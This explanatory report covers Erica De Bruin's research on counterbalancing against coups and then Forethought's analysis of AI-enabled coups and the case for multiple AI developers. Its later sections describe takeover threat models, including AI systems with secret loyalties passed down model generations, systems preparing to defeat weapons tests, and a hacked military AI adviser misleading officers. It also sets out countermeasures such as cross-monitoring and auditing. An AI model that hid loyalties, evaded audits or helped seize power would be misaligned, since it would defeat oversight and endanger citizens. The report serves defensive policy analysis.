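# Erica De Bruin's research on counterbalancing against coups, and the case for several AI developers

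## How counterbalancing is supposed to stop a coup

Rulers who fear their own army often build other armed forces in the hope that these would block a coup. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue similarly that if several independent AI developers exist, neither a developer nor anyone who controls one should be able to take over a state. Can rival armed forces stop a coup, and does the answer apply to rival AI developers?

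In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied the military half of that question using case studies and a large dataset on state security forces. Her account of how counterbalancing works matters as much as her results, because a finding about presidential guards applies elsewhere only if whatever made the guards effective is also present there.

### What counts as a counterweight

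A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. This definition is close to one that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne proposed in 2011. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) compare theirs with twelve others in *Forum*. De Bruin's essay in that collection breaks the concept into perpetrators (people inside the state apparatus), target (the sitting executive) and tactics (illegal, overt, and backed by force or the threat of it).

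Each part of the definition rules something out. Rebels who march on the capital from outside the state are fighting a civil war. When a president closes the legislature to stay in office, the executive is the perpetrator rather than the target, so the definition excludes that too. This is an executive coup, in which a sitting head of state seizes power by removing the remaining checks on the office. Political scientists usually call it a "self-coup" or *autogolpe*. The exclusion matters for anyone who wants to apply the research elsewhere. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes the book as a study of traditional military coups, not self-coups or insurrections, in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. In the *Forum* essay, she adds that many of the measures rulers take against traditional coups cannot defend against other attacks on democracy.

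Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to make coups less likely to happen or to succeed. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, lists several: rotating commanders so that they never get to know their troops well, purging rivals, restricting communication and joint training between branches of the military, and creating parallel forces. Sudduth uses the term only for measures that reduce the army's capacity to stage a coup. Higher pay and bigger budgets also fit the broader definition, but Sudduth treats them as a separate strategy because they buy goodwill while leaving officers better equipped to move against the ruler later.

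Many of these measures also make an army worse at fighting wars, which rulers may accept. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*, Iraq's prime minister Nouri al-Maliki divided and politicized his security forces, which then performed poorly against the Islamic State, but De Bruin argued in *Foreign Affairs* that his choices were rational.

Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which a regime keeps armed forces that are outside the regular military's chain of command and could resist the military. These forces, called counterweights, can be presidential guards, militarized police or militias. De Bruin gave two conditions for a counterweight in an interview published in November 2020 by Hamilton College, where she teaches. The force must report to the regime independently of the military's commanders, either through something like an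 interior ministry or directly to the executive. It must also have access to the centers of power that a military coup targets, so that it can intercept one.

A presidential guard that reports to the ruler and has its barracks near the palace meets both conditions and is the textbook case. A police force under army command does not count, however well armed it is, because the generals leading a coup could order it to stand aside or help. The same force would become a counterweight, even with no new recruits, if the ruler moved it to the interior ministry and kept armed police units in the capital.

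The second army brigade is harder to classify. It does not count as counterbalancing under De Bruin's definition because, even if its commander loathes the commander of the first brigade, both answer to the same general staff, and coup leaders at the top of the army could direct both through ordinary orders. Other scholars define the term differently. Sudduth, for example, includes splitting the military itself into rival forces that watch one another. Two studies of "counterbalancing" can therefore measure different things, which is one reason to check how each scholar counted before comparing their findings. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents the State Security Forces dataset, which De Bruin built to make such comparisons possible across states and over time.

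### From plot to new regime

A coup begins with a plot, in which a few officers decide to remove the ruler and sound out others whose troops they need, either to take part or to stay in barracks. Anyone they approach might betray them. In the attempt itself, the plotters act openly and try to seize the ruler, the main government buildings and the broadcasting stations. To consolidate power, they must then get the rest of the armed forces and the civil administration to obey them, and deal with any force that could still reverse the outcome.

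Most coup attempts pass without bloodshed, as De Bruin notes in the essay that Powell and colleagues published. If the plotters have lined up enough support beforehand, no troops need visibly move. Instead, "coup plotters simply announce that they have taken power," according to a line from her book quoted at the start of The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

An announcement can be enough because most officers are neither plotters nor committed defenders of the ruler. They have to choose a side within hours, and the right choice depends on what everyone else does. An officer faces a court-martial if he joins a coup that the rest of the army ignores or opposes one that it accepts. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his book *Seizing Power* (2014) around this problem. The historian Danny Orbach explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*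 (2017) that Singh rejected two older views of coups, as battles that the stronger side wins and as elections in which officers vote their convictions. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and backed the side they thought would win.

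Plotters who understand this use their broadcasts to claim that they have already won and that every important commander is with them, rather than to argue that their cause is just. If enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true. A coup with superior force can fail for the same reason. In Singh's reading of the 1991 Moscow coup, the junta was stronger than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The junta came to doubt that its troops would obey, called off the assault on the parliament, and collapsed soon afterwards.

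Orbach accepts the general point but thinks Singh leaves too much out. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and broadcast from it, yet President Erdogan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers seemed to be drifting toward the rebels until the emperor ordered the revolt put down and told his generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. After that, officers who believed the emperor was divine did not need to estimate the odds. So conviction can matter as well as calculation, and plotters today cannot count on controlling the news. But an officer without strong convictions still has to guess what his colleagues will do.

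### Coordination and resistance

A counterweight could interfere with this process in two ways, and De Bruin distinguishes them.

Counterbalancing might make coordination harder. Senior officers of a unified military meet often without raising suspicion. The commander of the presidential guard and the chief of the army staff have few ordinary reasons to meet, so a plot that includes both is harder to arrange and easier to notice. The plotters may have to launch the coup without the guard's agreement and hope that its officers declare support once they hear the plotters' broadcast. In her review for The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Emily VanMeter describes plotters in this position as having to rely on public statements in place of formal agreements.

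The other possibility is that counterbalancing gives some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. De Bruin argues that guards, militias and secret police develop organizational interests over time that are distinct from those of the regular military. A successful coup threatens those interests, because the new rulers would be tempted to demote or disband a force that the old ruler created and might rally against them from exile. They could promise not to, but the force would have little reason to believe them, since they would have both the motive and the power to break the promise once they were secure. VanMeter calls this a commitment problem. It gives the officers of a counterweight a stake in the ruler's survival even if they do not much like him.

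Both accounts predict that coups against a counterbalanced ruler fail more often, but they differ on how the failure happens. If counterbalancing works by making coordination harder, plots should reach fewer units, some should collapse before anyone moves, and attempts that do go ahead should fail amid confusion and mixed signals, perhaps without the counterweight ever leaving its barracks. The number of separate organizations should then matter a good deal. If counterbalancing works through resistance, the counterweight's soldiers should refuse to stand aside, and in many cases should shoot. Their weapons, their distance from the palace and what they stand to lose should then matter more than the number of forces. A historian with good records of a failed coup can often tell which happened.

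### An illustration with numbers

De Bruin sets out the argument in words. Jerg Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, wrote in a note on the book that he would have liked defined actors and formal notation for the costs, benefits and probabilities. The following numbers were invented for this report as an illustration.

Suppose an army officer in the capital hears on the radio that a group of generals has taken power, and he estimates that the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Joining gains him 10 if the coup succeeds and loses him 20 if it fails. Resisting gains him 10 if it fails and loses him 20 if it succeeds. Waiting gets him 0 either way. The expected payoff of joining is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, and that of resisting is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. He should therefore join if *p* is above two thirds, resist if it is below one third, and otherwise wait.

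Suppose first that the army is the only armed force. The generals sound confident and nobody seems to be opposing them, so the officer puts *p* at 0.8. Joining is then worth 4, waiting 0 and resisting −14. He joins, which gives the next officer a reason to join too.

If there is also a presidential guard that he expects will fight the coup, he lowers *p* to 0.5. Joining and resisting are then each worth −5, so he waits. If he then realizes that other officers are making the same calculation and also staying in barracks, he may lower *p* again, to 0.3, where resisting is worth 1 and joining −11. Only his forecast has changed, not his loyalties or rewards.

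A guard officer's payoffs differ from the army officer's only if the coup succeeds. The new rulers then disband his unit, and he loses 15 if he joined or waited and 20 if he resisted.

| Officer | Chance of success (*p*) | Join | Wait | Resist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | −14 | Join |
| Army | 0.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | Wait |
| Army | 0.3 | −11 | 0 | 1 | Resist |
| Guard | 0.8 | −16 | −12 | −14 | Wait |
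| Guard | 0.5 | −17.5 | −7.5 | −5 | Resist |
| Guard | 0.3 | −18.5 | −4.5 | 1 | Resist |

With these payoffs, the guard officer never does better by joining the coup. He resists at any *p* below two thirds, while the army officer resists only if *p* is below one third. This is a simple example of the resistance mechanism. But when *p* is 0.8, even the guard officer waits. A guard that believes the coup has already succeeded may do nothing. This is why the plotters aim their broadcast at the guard's barracks too, and why a counterweight protects the ruler only if people expect it to fight.

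The army officer's side of the table also shows why the two mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outcomes alone. He would lower *p* to 0.5 just as readily if he knew that the generals had never managed to speak to the guard, even if no guardsman intended to fire. The coup could fail the same way in both cases, and only the guard's conduct would differ. The example leaves out the danger of being killed in the fighting, which would make joining and resisting less attractive and waiting more attractive.

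### What De Bruin's theory predicts

The clearest hypothesis is that a coup attempt, once under way, is less likely to succeed against a ruler with counterweights than against one without them.

The theory is much less clear about whether counterweights also reduce the number of coup attempts. Officers who expect to fail should be less inclined to try. But De Bruin also expects resentment, because money, equipment and standing that might have gone to the army go to its rival, and soldiers may see the new force as a sign that the ruler distrusts them. Which effect is stronger could depend on timing. A new guard offends the army at once, but it has few trained men and no reputation for fighting, so the ruler may face the army's resentment for a while before the guard offers any protection.

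Her remaining hypothesis is that counterbalancing could turn a failed or half-finished coup into a civil war. Orbach reports from Singh's work that in an undivided army the losing side in a coup tends to surrender or flee, because both sides want to rule the country without wrecking it. De Bruin argues that counterbalancing can give soldiers and police reason to keep fighting, because it changes what they expect to gain or lose from the ruler's overthrow. Guardsmen who expect the new rulers to disband their unit have less to lose by holding out, and they have the weapons and the command structure to do it. The same incentive makes them useful to the ruler when the coup begins.

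## What the data and case studies show about benefits and costs

De Bruin's predictions concern how many coup attempts a ruler faces, what share of them succeed, and how often they turn into wars. To test these predictions, she collected her own data on which rulers had counterweights and when. Hamilton College reports that she began the work for her dissertation and later expanded it with a research award and a team of students.

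### How De Bruin counted counterweights

The resulting State Security Forces dataset covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. For each force, De Bruin recorded who commanded it, who served in it, what equipment it had and where it operated. She also counted the forces and potential counterweights in each state. In 2021 she described drawing on over 2,200 sources, including official records, press reports and coup participants' recollections.

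De Bruin counts a force as a "potential" counterweight based on its reporting line and its access to the centers of power, regardless of its loyalty. A guard that would desert therefore counts the same as one that would fight. If she had classified forces by how they behaved during coups, the finding that counterweights stop coups would have been true by definition.

De Bruin published her main statistical results in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), three years before the article that presents the dataset. She used the cross-national data she had then, along with sixteen case studies. The totals of 375 forces and 110 countries describe the 2021 dataset, not the 2018 article's sample.

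### Coups against counterbalanced rulers fail more often

The 2018 article supports her clearest prediction, that a coup attempt is less likely to succeed against a ruler who counterbalances. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, counted 465 coup attempts worldwide since 1950. About half succeeded, which leaves plenty of room for such an effect. Researchers commonly count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

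Counterweights and failed coups might occur together only because weak armies tend to fail at coups and also let rulers build rival forces. De Bruin checked this in her book and, according to The Strategy Bridge, found that military strength correlates only weakly with coup success and with counterbalancing. Military strength is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

Statistics on outcomes cannot show whether coup attempts failed because of resistance or poor coordination, but the sixteen case studies can help. A researcher can check in each case whether the plotters tried to recruit officers of the counterweight, whether the plot leaked or collapsed as a result, and what the counterweight's soldiers did once the coup began. De Bruin found that resistance, or the threat of it, was much more prominent than coordination problems.

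Twelve of the sixteen coup attempts failed and four succeeded. The sample needs to include successes because, as De Bruin points out, many earlier studies looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power. Those cases alone can't show whether the rulers' guards or something else saved them.

Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi is one of the cases in the book. It had a paramilitary police force, the General Service Unit, with a chain of command separate from the military's. On 1 August 1982, junior members of the air force seized air bases and the national radio station and announced that they had overthrown Moi. Despite the broadcast, the General Service Unit and loyal army troops fought them and crushed the revolt within about a day.

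But most of the army also sided with Moi, so the police unit was not solely responsible for the coup's failure. The airmen had evidently not secured the army's support beforehand, so both resistance and poor coordination contributed. De Bruin's conclusion that resistance matters more rests on her judgment of how much each factor mattered across sixteen cases, and another scholar might judge a few of them differently.

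*If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a later study of coups between 1950 and 2017, finds that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader, and that capture is less likely if the regime has already created a presidential guard. A guard that prevents capture also gives undecided officers a reason to doubt that the coup has succeeded.

### New forces and new coup attempts

De Bruin's theory left open whether counterweights also reduce the number of coup attempts. In 2018 she found no such reduction, and she found that an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Hamilton College (2015) had summarized an earlier conference paper of hers as showing that counterbalancing "frequently backfires," which is a broader claim than the published result.

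Gassebner and colleagues organize theories of coups with a formula that makes the result less puzzling. They assume that plotters compare the status quo with the expected value of a coup, *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff from success and *C* the negative payoff from failure. A counterweight lowers *p*, but it also makes the status quo worse for the army if it takes away the army's money and standing.

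Suppose a group of colonels would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 20 from a failed one, and they put the probability of success, *p*, at 0.6. The coup's expected value is then −2, so they stay loyal as long as the status quo is worth 0 to them. The ruler then creates a guard, which lowers *p* to 0.5 and the coup's expected value to −5. If the colonels' loss of budget and prestige has also lowered the value of the status quo to −6, they will attempt the coup, even though they think it is less likely to succeed than before.

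Ghana is the book's example of counterbalancing that failed. President Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard regiment, equipped it better than the regular army and took it out of the army's chain of command. Army and police officers overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. As the theory predicts, the guard resisted, and it defended the presidential residence for several hours before surrendering. Some of the army officers later wrote bitterly about the guard's privileges and their own soldiers' worn-out uniforms. They also had other grievances, including the failing economy and Nkrumah's removal of the most senior army commanders the year before.

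De Bruin compared Ghana with three other countries whose rulers created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. In Mali, Modibo Keita developed a popular militia, and officers overthrew him in 1968. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. The comparison suggested that some types of force offend the army more than others, so she divided her statistical data by type. The Strategy Bridge reports that new popular militias and new intelligence services increased the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk.

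Mali fits that pattern but Ghana does not, because Ghana's new force was a presidential guard. The contrast between types is also uncertain. Coups are rare, and rulers create few forces of any one type, so the data may contain too few cases to detect an effect of presidential guards.

A ruler's risk of losing office to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. An established counterweight should reduce that risk, since De Bruin's results imply that attempts are about as frequent with one as without one, but fewer succeed. A new counterweight could raise or lower the risk in its first year. If it makes an attempt 50 percent more likely, the chance of success must fall by more than a third for the ruler to be safer. In her 2021 account of the book, De Bruin wrote that counterbalancing may ultimately make regimes "more, not less, insecure," partly because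 of the danger of civil war.

### Escalation to civil war

Few coup attempts lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight increases the risk. Her book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one that became a civil war in 1965.

In September 1963 the Dominican armed forces removed the elected president, Juan Bosch. On 24 April 1965, officers who wanted him back rebelled against the civilian junta, which fell within a day. General Elías Wessin y Wessin refused to accept its fall. He commanded an elite force, with its own tanks, that the Trujillo dictatorship had set up to watch over the other services. His troops and the air force attacked the rebels, who armed civilians, and fighting spread through the capital. American troops landed on 28 April, and a provisional government took office only in September.

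Wessin's force also existed in 1963, but he was one of the leaders of that year's coup, and no comparable force opposed him. In 1965 the rebels wanted to restore the president he had overthrown. Wessin and his troops could expect to suffer if the rebels won, and they turned the coup into a war. A separate force will prolong a coup only if its members expect to lose from the outcome.

De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood*, collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups against rulers who counterbalanced were no more violent than coups against rulers who did not, which appears to conflict with her finding above. Just under half of the attempts involved deaths. Coups by senior officers were less bloody than those by junior officers and enlisted men, and coups against military regimes were less bloody than those against civilian dictatorships.

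The two findings measure different things. The 2019 article is about deaths during the coup attempt. The book's claim is about whether the attempt leads to a civil war, in which most of the killing may come later. Because escalation is rare, its frequency can change a good deal without much effect on the typical coup. If 2 in 100 attempts became civil wars without a counterweight and 6 in 100 with one, the risk would have tripled, yet 94 of the 100 coups against counterbalanced rulers would still have ended without a war. (These figures are invented.)

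The 2019 result is still a little hard to reconcile with the resistance argument, because we might expect more bloodshed when soldiers resist a coup. One possible explanation is that the threat of resistance is often enough, since plotters who learn that the guard will fight may surrender before much shooting starts. De Bruin emphasizes this threat in her case studies, which is consistent with the explanation, but the death counts alone cannot confirm it.

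### Whether counterbalancing causes these results

A ruler who hears rumors of a coup plot has good reason to create a presidential guard. If the plotters then act, the new guard will have preceded the coup without provoking it. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges in her book that she cannot show empirically that her explanation is better than this one. In Ghana, for example, Nkrumah survived a grenade attack in 1962 and a shooting in 1964, so he already had violent enemies when he was building up his guard.

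Kyzym (2025) studied how autocrats manage to counterbalance despite the risk of military retaliation. His paper, *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online November 2025), used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counterbalancing after failed coups with the change over the same period in regimes that had none. Failed coups led to a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing.

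Failed coups also tend to be followed by further attempts. Gassebner and colleagues found that previous coups were among the best predictors of new ones. Together, these two findings could explain De Bruin's result about new forces even if creating those forces doesn't provoke coups. A coup might fail, the ruler might respond by creating a militia, and the discontent that caused the first attempt might then cause another. A researcher can adjust for recent coup attempts, but not for plots that only the ruler's intelligence service knew about.

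The pattern Kyzym found could also bias the result in the opposite direction. An army that has just failed in a coup attempt, and whose boldest officers are in prison, presumably cannot retaliate. If rulers wait for such moments to create new forces, those forces will provoke fewer coups than they would have at other times. De Bruin's estimate would then understate the danger to a ruler who picks the wrong moment. The published findings don't show which bias is larger.

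The finding that coups fail more often against rulers with counterweights has a separate weakness, because researchers can observe success or failure only when someone attempts a coup. Suppose rulers without counterweights face 10 attempts, of which 5 succeed. Rulers with counterweights face 10 similar attempts, of which 5 also succeed, plus 5 rash attempts by angry officers who have no real chance. The success rate is 50 percent without counterweights and 33 percent with them, even though the counterweights stop nobody and five rulers fall in each group.

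The figures could also understate the protection that counterweights provide. If counterweights discourage all but the best-prepared plotters, the attempts that remain will succeed unusually often. The case studies are the best available check because they show whether a counterweight's soldiers opposed the coup, as they did in Kenya. Sixteen cases cannot show how common such resistance is among all coups, but they make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to rash attempts.

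The results may also depend on how researchers measure counterbalancing. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 possible causes of coups with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions to see which associations held when they changed the other variables in the model. They measured coup-proofing by the effective number of military organizations, an index by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt. The index equals 1 divided by the sum of each organization's squared share of personnel, so two forces of equal size score 2. It depends on the relative size of the forces, while De Bruin's count depends on the chain of command and access to the centers of power. The two measures can therefore differ widely for the same country.

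| Armed forces | Effective number | Counterweights on De Bruin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Army of 100,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Army of 98,000; palace guard of 2,000 reporting to the president | 1.04 | 1 |
| Army of 60,000; marine corps of 40,000 under the same general staff | 1.92 | 0 |

In the regressions by Gassebner and colleagues, this index had no reliable relationship with coup attempts. In models that compared countries within the same region, the average estimate was almost exactly zero, and only about 1 percent of the estimates were statistically significant. Of the four earlier studies that used a coup-proofing measure, one linked coup-proofing to fewer attempts, one found a nonlinear relationship, and two found no consistent relationship.

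Gassebner and colleagues warn that a null result in their test does not show a factor to be irrelevant. They also tested only straight-line or logarithmic relationships, so they could have missed a coup risk that falls when a country adds its first rival force and rises when it adds its third. Their average standard error, 0.0007 a month, is compatible with an effect of roughly 1.7 percentage points a year in either direction. An effect of that size would be substantial, because the 465 attempts average about one per country every twenty years, or 5 percent a year.

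Two different measures give similar results for the number of coup attempts, and Gutmann wrote in his note on the book that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He and his coauthors did not examine whether attempts succeed, which is where De Bruin finds the benefit. In the same note, he asked for a test of how the results for coup success change when researchers use different indicators of counterbalancing.

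## What writers on AI-enabled coups take from De Bruin

In De Bruin's case studies, coups mostly failed because armed people resisted them or threatened to. Some writers on AI worry that future coups could happen without armed people on either side. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out that worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the Oxford research organization Forethought released in April 2025. Among other things, they recommend that governments get military AI from several independent providers.

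In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes state power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. This definition is wider than De Bruin's because it includes executive coups. Davidson and his coauthors think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to stage one. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

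### Three ways to do without supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought identifies three risk factors that would weaken this check.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader or a small group over the law and institutions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that fears a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers, under pressure to deliver quickly, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused. The head of state acts openly throughout and may have a legal case. Davidson said in episode *46* of AXRP, an AI safety podcast,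 in August 2025 that he could not be confident that the text of the US Constitution rules out such an army.

Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually some of these systems design the weapons the army buys. The army may test the weapons carefully, but by then secretly loyal systems have had several generations to prepare for the tests.

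The chief executive has a harder technical problem than the head of state because he must keep the AI system's loyalty to him secret. Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the old system, and discover the loyalty.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, government centralization and the automation of AI research could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Automation could also leave fewer people within each company with access to its best systems, since researchers would no longer need those systems for their work. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that a leader who secretly diverted 1 percent of a company's computing power to planning a takeover might have the equivalent of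 a million capable people working on it.

The risk factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI for research could plant secret loyalties that auditors with weaker AI would miss.

Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. This argument is the closest in the report to the case for counterbalancing, but Davidson and his coauthors do not cite De Bruin for it.

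### What they cite her for

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups states that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Footnote 58 supports this with three examples from page 16 of De Bruin's book: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. All three groups were smaller than a typical battalion. Forethought takes the examples to suggest that a coup could succeed even if AI controlled only part of a country's military.

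The footnote wrongly dates the Gabon coup to 1963 and describes it as successful. It took place in February 1964, and French troops restored President Léon M'ba within about two days. It therefore failed by the usual rule, which requires plotters to hold power for at least seven days. The other two examples still support the general point. Gabon shows why the condition about other forces matters, since 150 soldiers captured the president but could not hold off the French.

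In the same footnote, Davidson and his coauthors list reasons other forces might stay out of a coup, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, confusion and inertia. They add that someone who gained control of military AI could also use it to stop other systems from opposing the coup. De Bruin's research on counterweights is directly relevant to this problem, but in the footnote they use only the numbers from her book.

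The authors rely more on Naunihal Singh's work on officers' expectations to explain how coups succeed. In one scenario, a few officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for strategic advice, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would have the same effect as broadcasting the claim from a captured radio station, except that each officer would hear it from a system he trusted for advice.

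Forethought also uses the word "coup-proof", though in a different sense from De Bruin's. Davidson and his coauthors want to coup-proof any central government AI project, with oversight by legislators and courts, so that nobody, including the ruler, can use it to seize power.

De Bruin's name appears once more, in a list of several dozen people whom the authors thank for comments and criticisms. According to a notice below the list, the report does not represent the reviewers' views, so her inclusion does not show that she endorses its argument or recommendations.

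At least one AI paper cites De Bruin for counterbalancing. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue that the comparison with computing is useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. A footnote about small coups and a brief comparison in an appendix only weakly connect De Bruin's work to the case for several AI developers, so that case has to rest mainly on AI writers' own arguments.

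### Forethought's own case for several developers

The most specific proposal is what Forethought calls a balance of production. No single supplier should provide so much of a country's military AI that subverting its own products would be enough for a coup. The suppliers also must not all use the same company's AI to design their weapons, because that company could then subvert every weapon without any supplier knowing. The proposal therefore requires several AI projects as well as several suppliers.

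An invented example shows how the two requirements fit together. Suppose that anyone who controls 40 percent of a country's military AI can carry out a coup, and that three suppliers share the market. The last column of the table gives the largest share of the military AI that one conspirator could subvert from inside either a supplier or an AI project that suppliers depend on.

| Suppliers' shares | AI projects behind them | Largest share one conspirator could subvert |
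|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | Three separate projects | 50 percent: enough for a coup |
| 34, 33 and 33 percent | Three separate projects | 34 percent: not enough |
| 34, 33 and 33 percent | One project behind two suppliers | 66 or 67 percent: enough |
| 34, 33 and 33 percent | One project behind all three | 100 percent: enough |

In the first row, having three suppliers does not help, because the largest can act alone. In the second, conspirators in at least two companies would have to work together. The last two rows have the same suppliers and shares as the second, but the protection is gone. A defense ministry that looked only at its own contracts would see no difference between the last three rows.

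Forethought gives a reason to expect the last row in practice. If one project's AI is much better than the rest at weapons research, contractors may have to use it to remain competitive. Similarly, in the scenario about the hacked adviser, the military has several providers to choose from, but most officers use the same system because it is the best.

The 40 percent threshold is also generous. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Three equal suppliers would then each have more than three times the force required, and a government would need at least eleven equal suppliers to keep each one below 10 percent. How much force a coup takes depends on what everyone else does, as it did in Gabon and Dahomey. Dividing production helps much more if the systems that remain loyal will resist.

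In the same interview, Davidson described another arrangement that relies less on market shares, in which two companies' systems share control of each robot. OpenAI's system might operate the robot, for example, while Anthropic's could shut it down. A conspirator at the first company could then subvert the controls of every robot in the army and still fail, if the second company's system detected the subversion and shut the robots down. The shutdown system would need protection too, since anyone who subverted it could switch off robots that might have stopped a coup.

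In the 2025 report, Forethought makes the same idea more general, arguing that projects with similar capabilities could deploy AI systems to monitor one another wherever the stakes are high. This would limit the harm from one project's secretly loyal systems. Such monitoring becomes impossible if one project has a large lead, because the weaker systems might not understand what they were watching, and nobody outside the leading project would know its latest methods for hiding a loyalty.

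Outside auditors face the same difficulty. Davidson and his coauthors want them to have AI for research as powerful as any the company's executives can use, and access to the audited system's internal workings and training data. They cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. This result supports the demand for access, but it is weaker evidence that auditors could find a loyalty that a much more capable AI had worked to conceal.

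If there were only one project, the government and the military would depend on it for all their AI, so any secret loyalty or security flaw in its systems could affect everything they used. The project would also have less reason to share its best capabilities, since no competitor could take its customers.

### What several suppliers would leave unsolved

Davidson and his coauthors write that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is much higher with a single project, but that with several equally capable companies "there is still a serious risk" that executives or senior officials could seize power.

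Dividing production among several companies guards mainly against secret loyalty. Suppose a government buys robots from three honest, independent companies, all programmed to obey the president. No supplier can carry out a coup, but the president commands the whole force. Forethought therefore proposes a separate rule that no individual should control enough military AI for a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several people.

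In the AXRP interview, Davidson also doubted that a handful of companies could resist a government that demanded AI without safeguards. He still thought several regulated projects would probably carry less risk of a coup than one central project. He said arms manufacturers have not used their own weapons to take power because they need soldiers to operate them and several manufacturers would have to collude. AI could remove the first obstacle through autonomous weapons, and the second if only one, two or three companies have the most powerful systems.

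A government also cannot assume that companies which are equal today will stay equal. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the first company to automate AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. For perhaps a year, only one project might have the best system, even though several companies appeared to be at the frontier. A balance of production that worked when the government signed its contracts could fail during that year.

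Forethought's later newsletter post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), gives multiple providers much less attention and concentrates on how governments use AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. It cites reports that the US government had already used Anthropic's Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran. Its proposals include laws on military AI, logs of government use, stronger auditing by Congress and training AI systems to follow the law.

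The post does not recommend buying from several providers. Its closest suggestion is that any future government-led AI project should include guarantees of access "so one company doesn't end up controlling the stack", meaning all the layers of technology the project depends on. It also repeats the idea of limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, which would apply to a president or a general no matter how many companies had built the weapons.

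## Whether several AI developers would work like rival security forces

None of the writers discussed so far sets out the comparison between rival armed forces and rival AI developers as a full argument. Spelled out, it would run roughly like this:

1. A seizure of power is less likely to succeed if forces outside the plotters' control can oppose it.
2. If several companies develop advanced AI, some of them will be outside the control of anyone who tries to seize power.
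3. Those companies, or their AI systems, will oppose the attempt.
4. No single plot or flaw will compromise all of them at once.
5. They will be capable enough to stop the most advanced developer.
6. Having several developers will not create dangers as large as the one it removes.

Several developers should therefore make it harder for any one of them, or for anyone who controls one, to take over a state.

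De Bruin's research supports the first premise as it applies to military coups. She did not study AI, and the other five premises are conjecture to varying degrees.

### Whom a rival force protects

Counterweights usually answer to the ruler. They protect whoever is in office, including dictators, and do not restrain a ruler who wants more power than the law allows. De Bruin added in a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that counterbalancing can create incentives to repress civilians.

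South Korea offers a recent example, though not one of De Bruin's. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament overturned the decree and impeached him. On 3 January 2025 investigators tried to arrest him, and his security service turned them away. According to Reuters' *Head of South Korea Yoon's security finds himself in spotlight* (2025), the head of that service reported directly to Yoon, and the same reporting line would make a presidential guard useful against a coup by generals.

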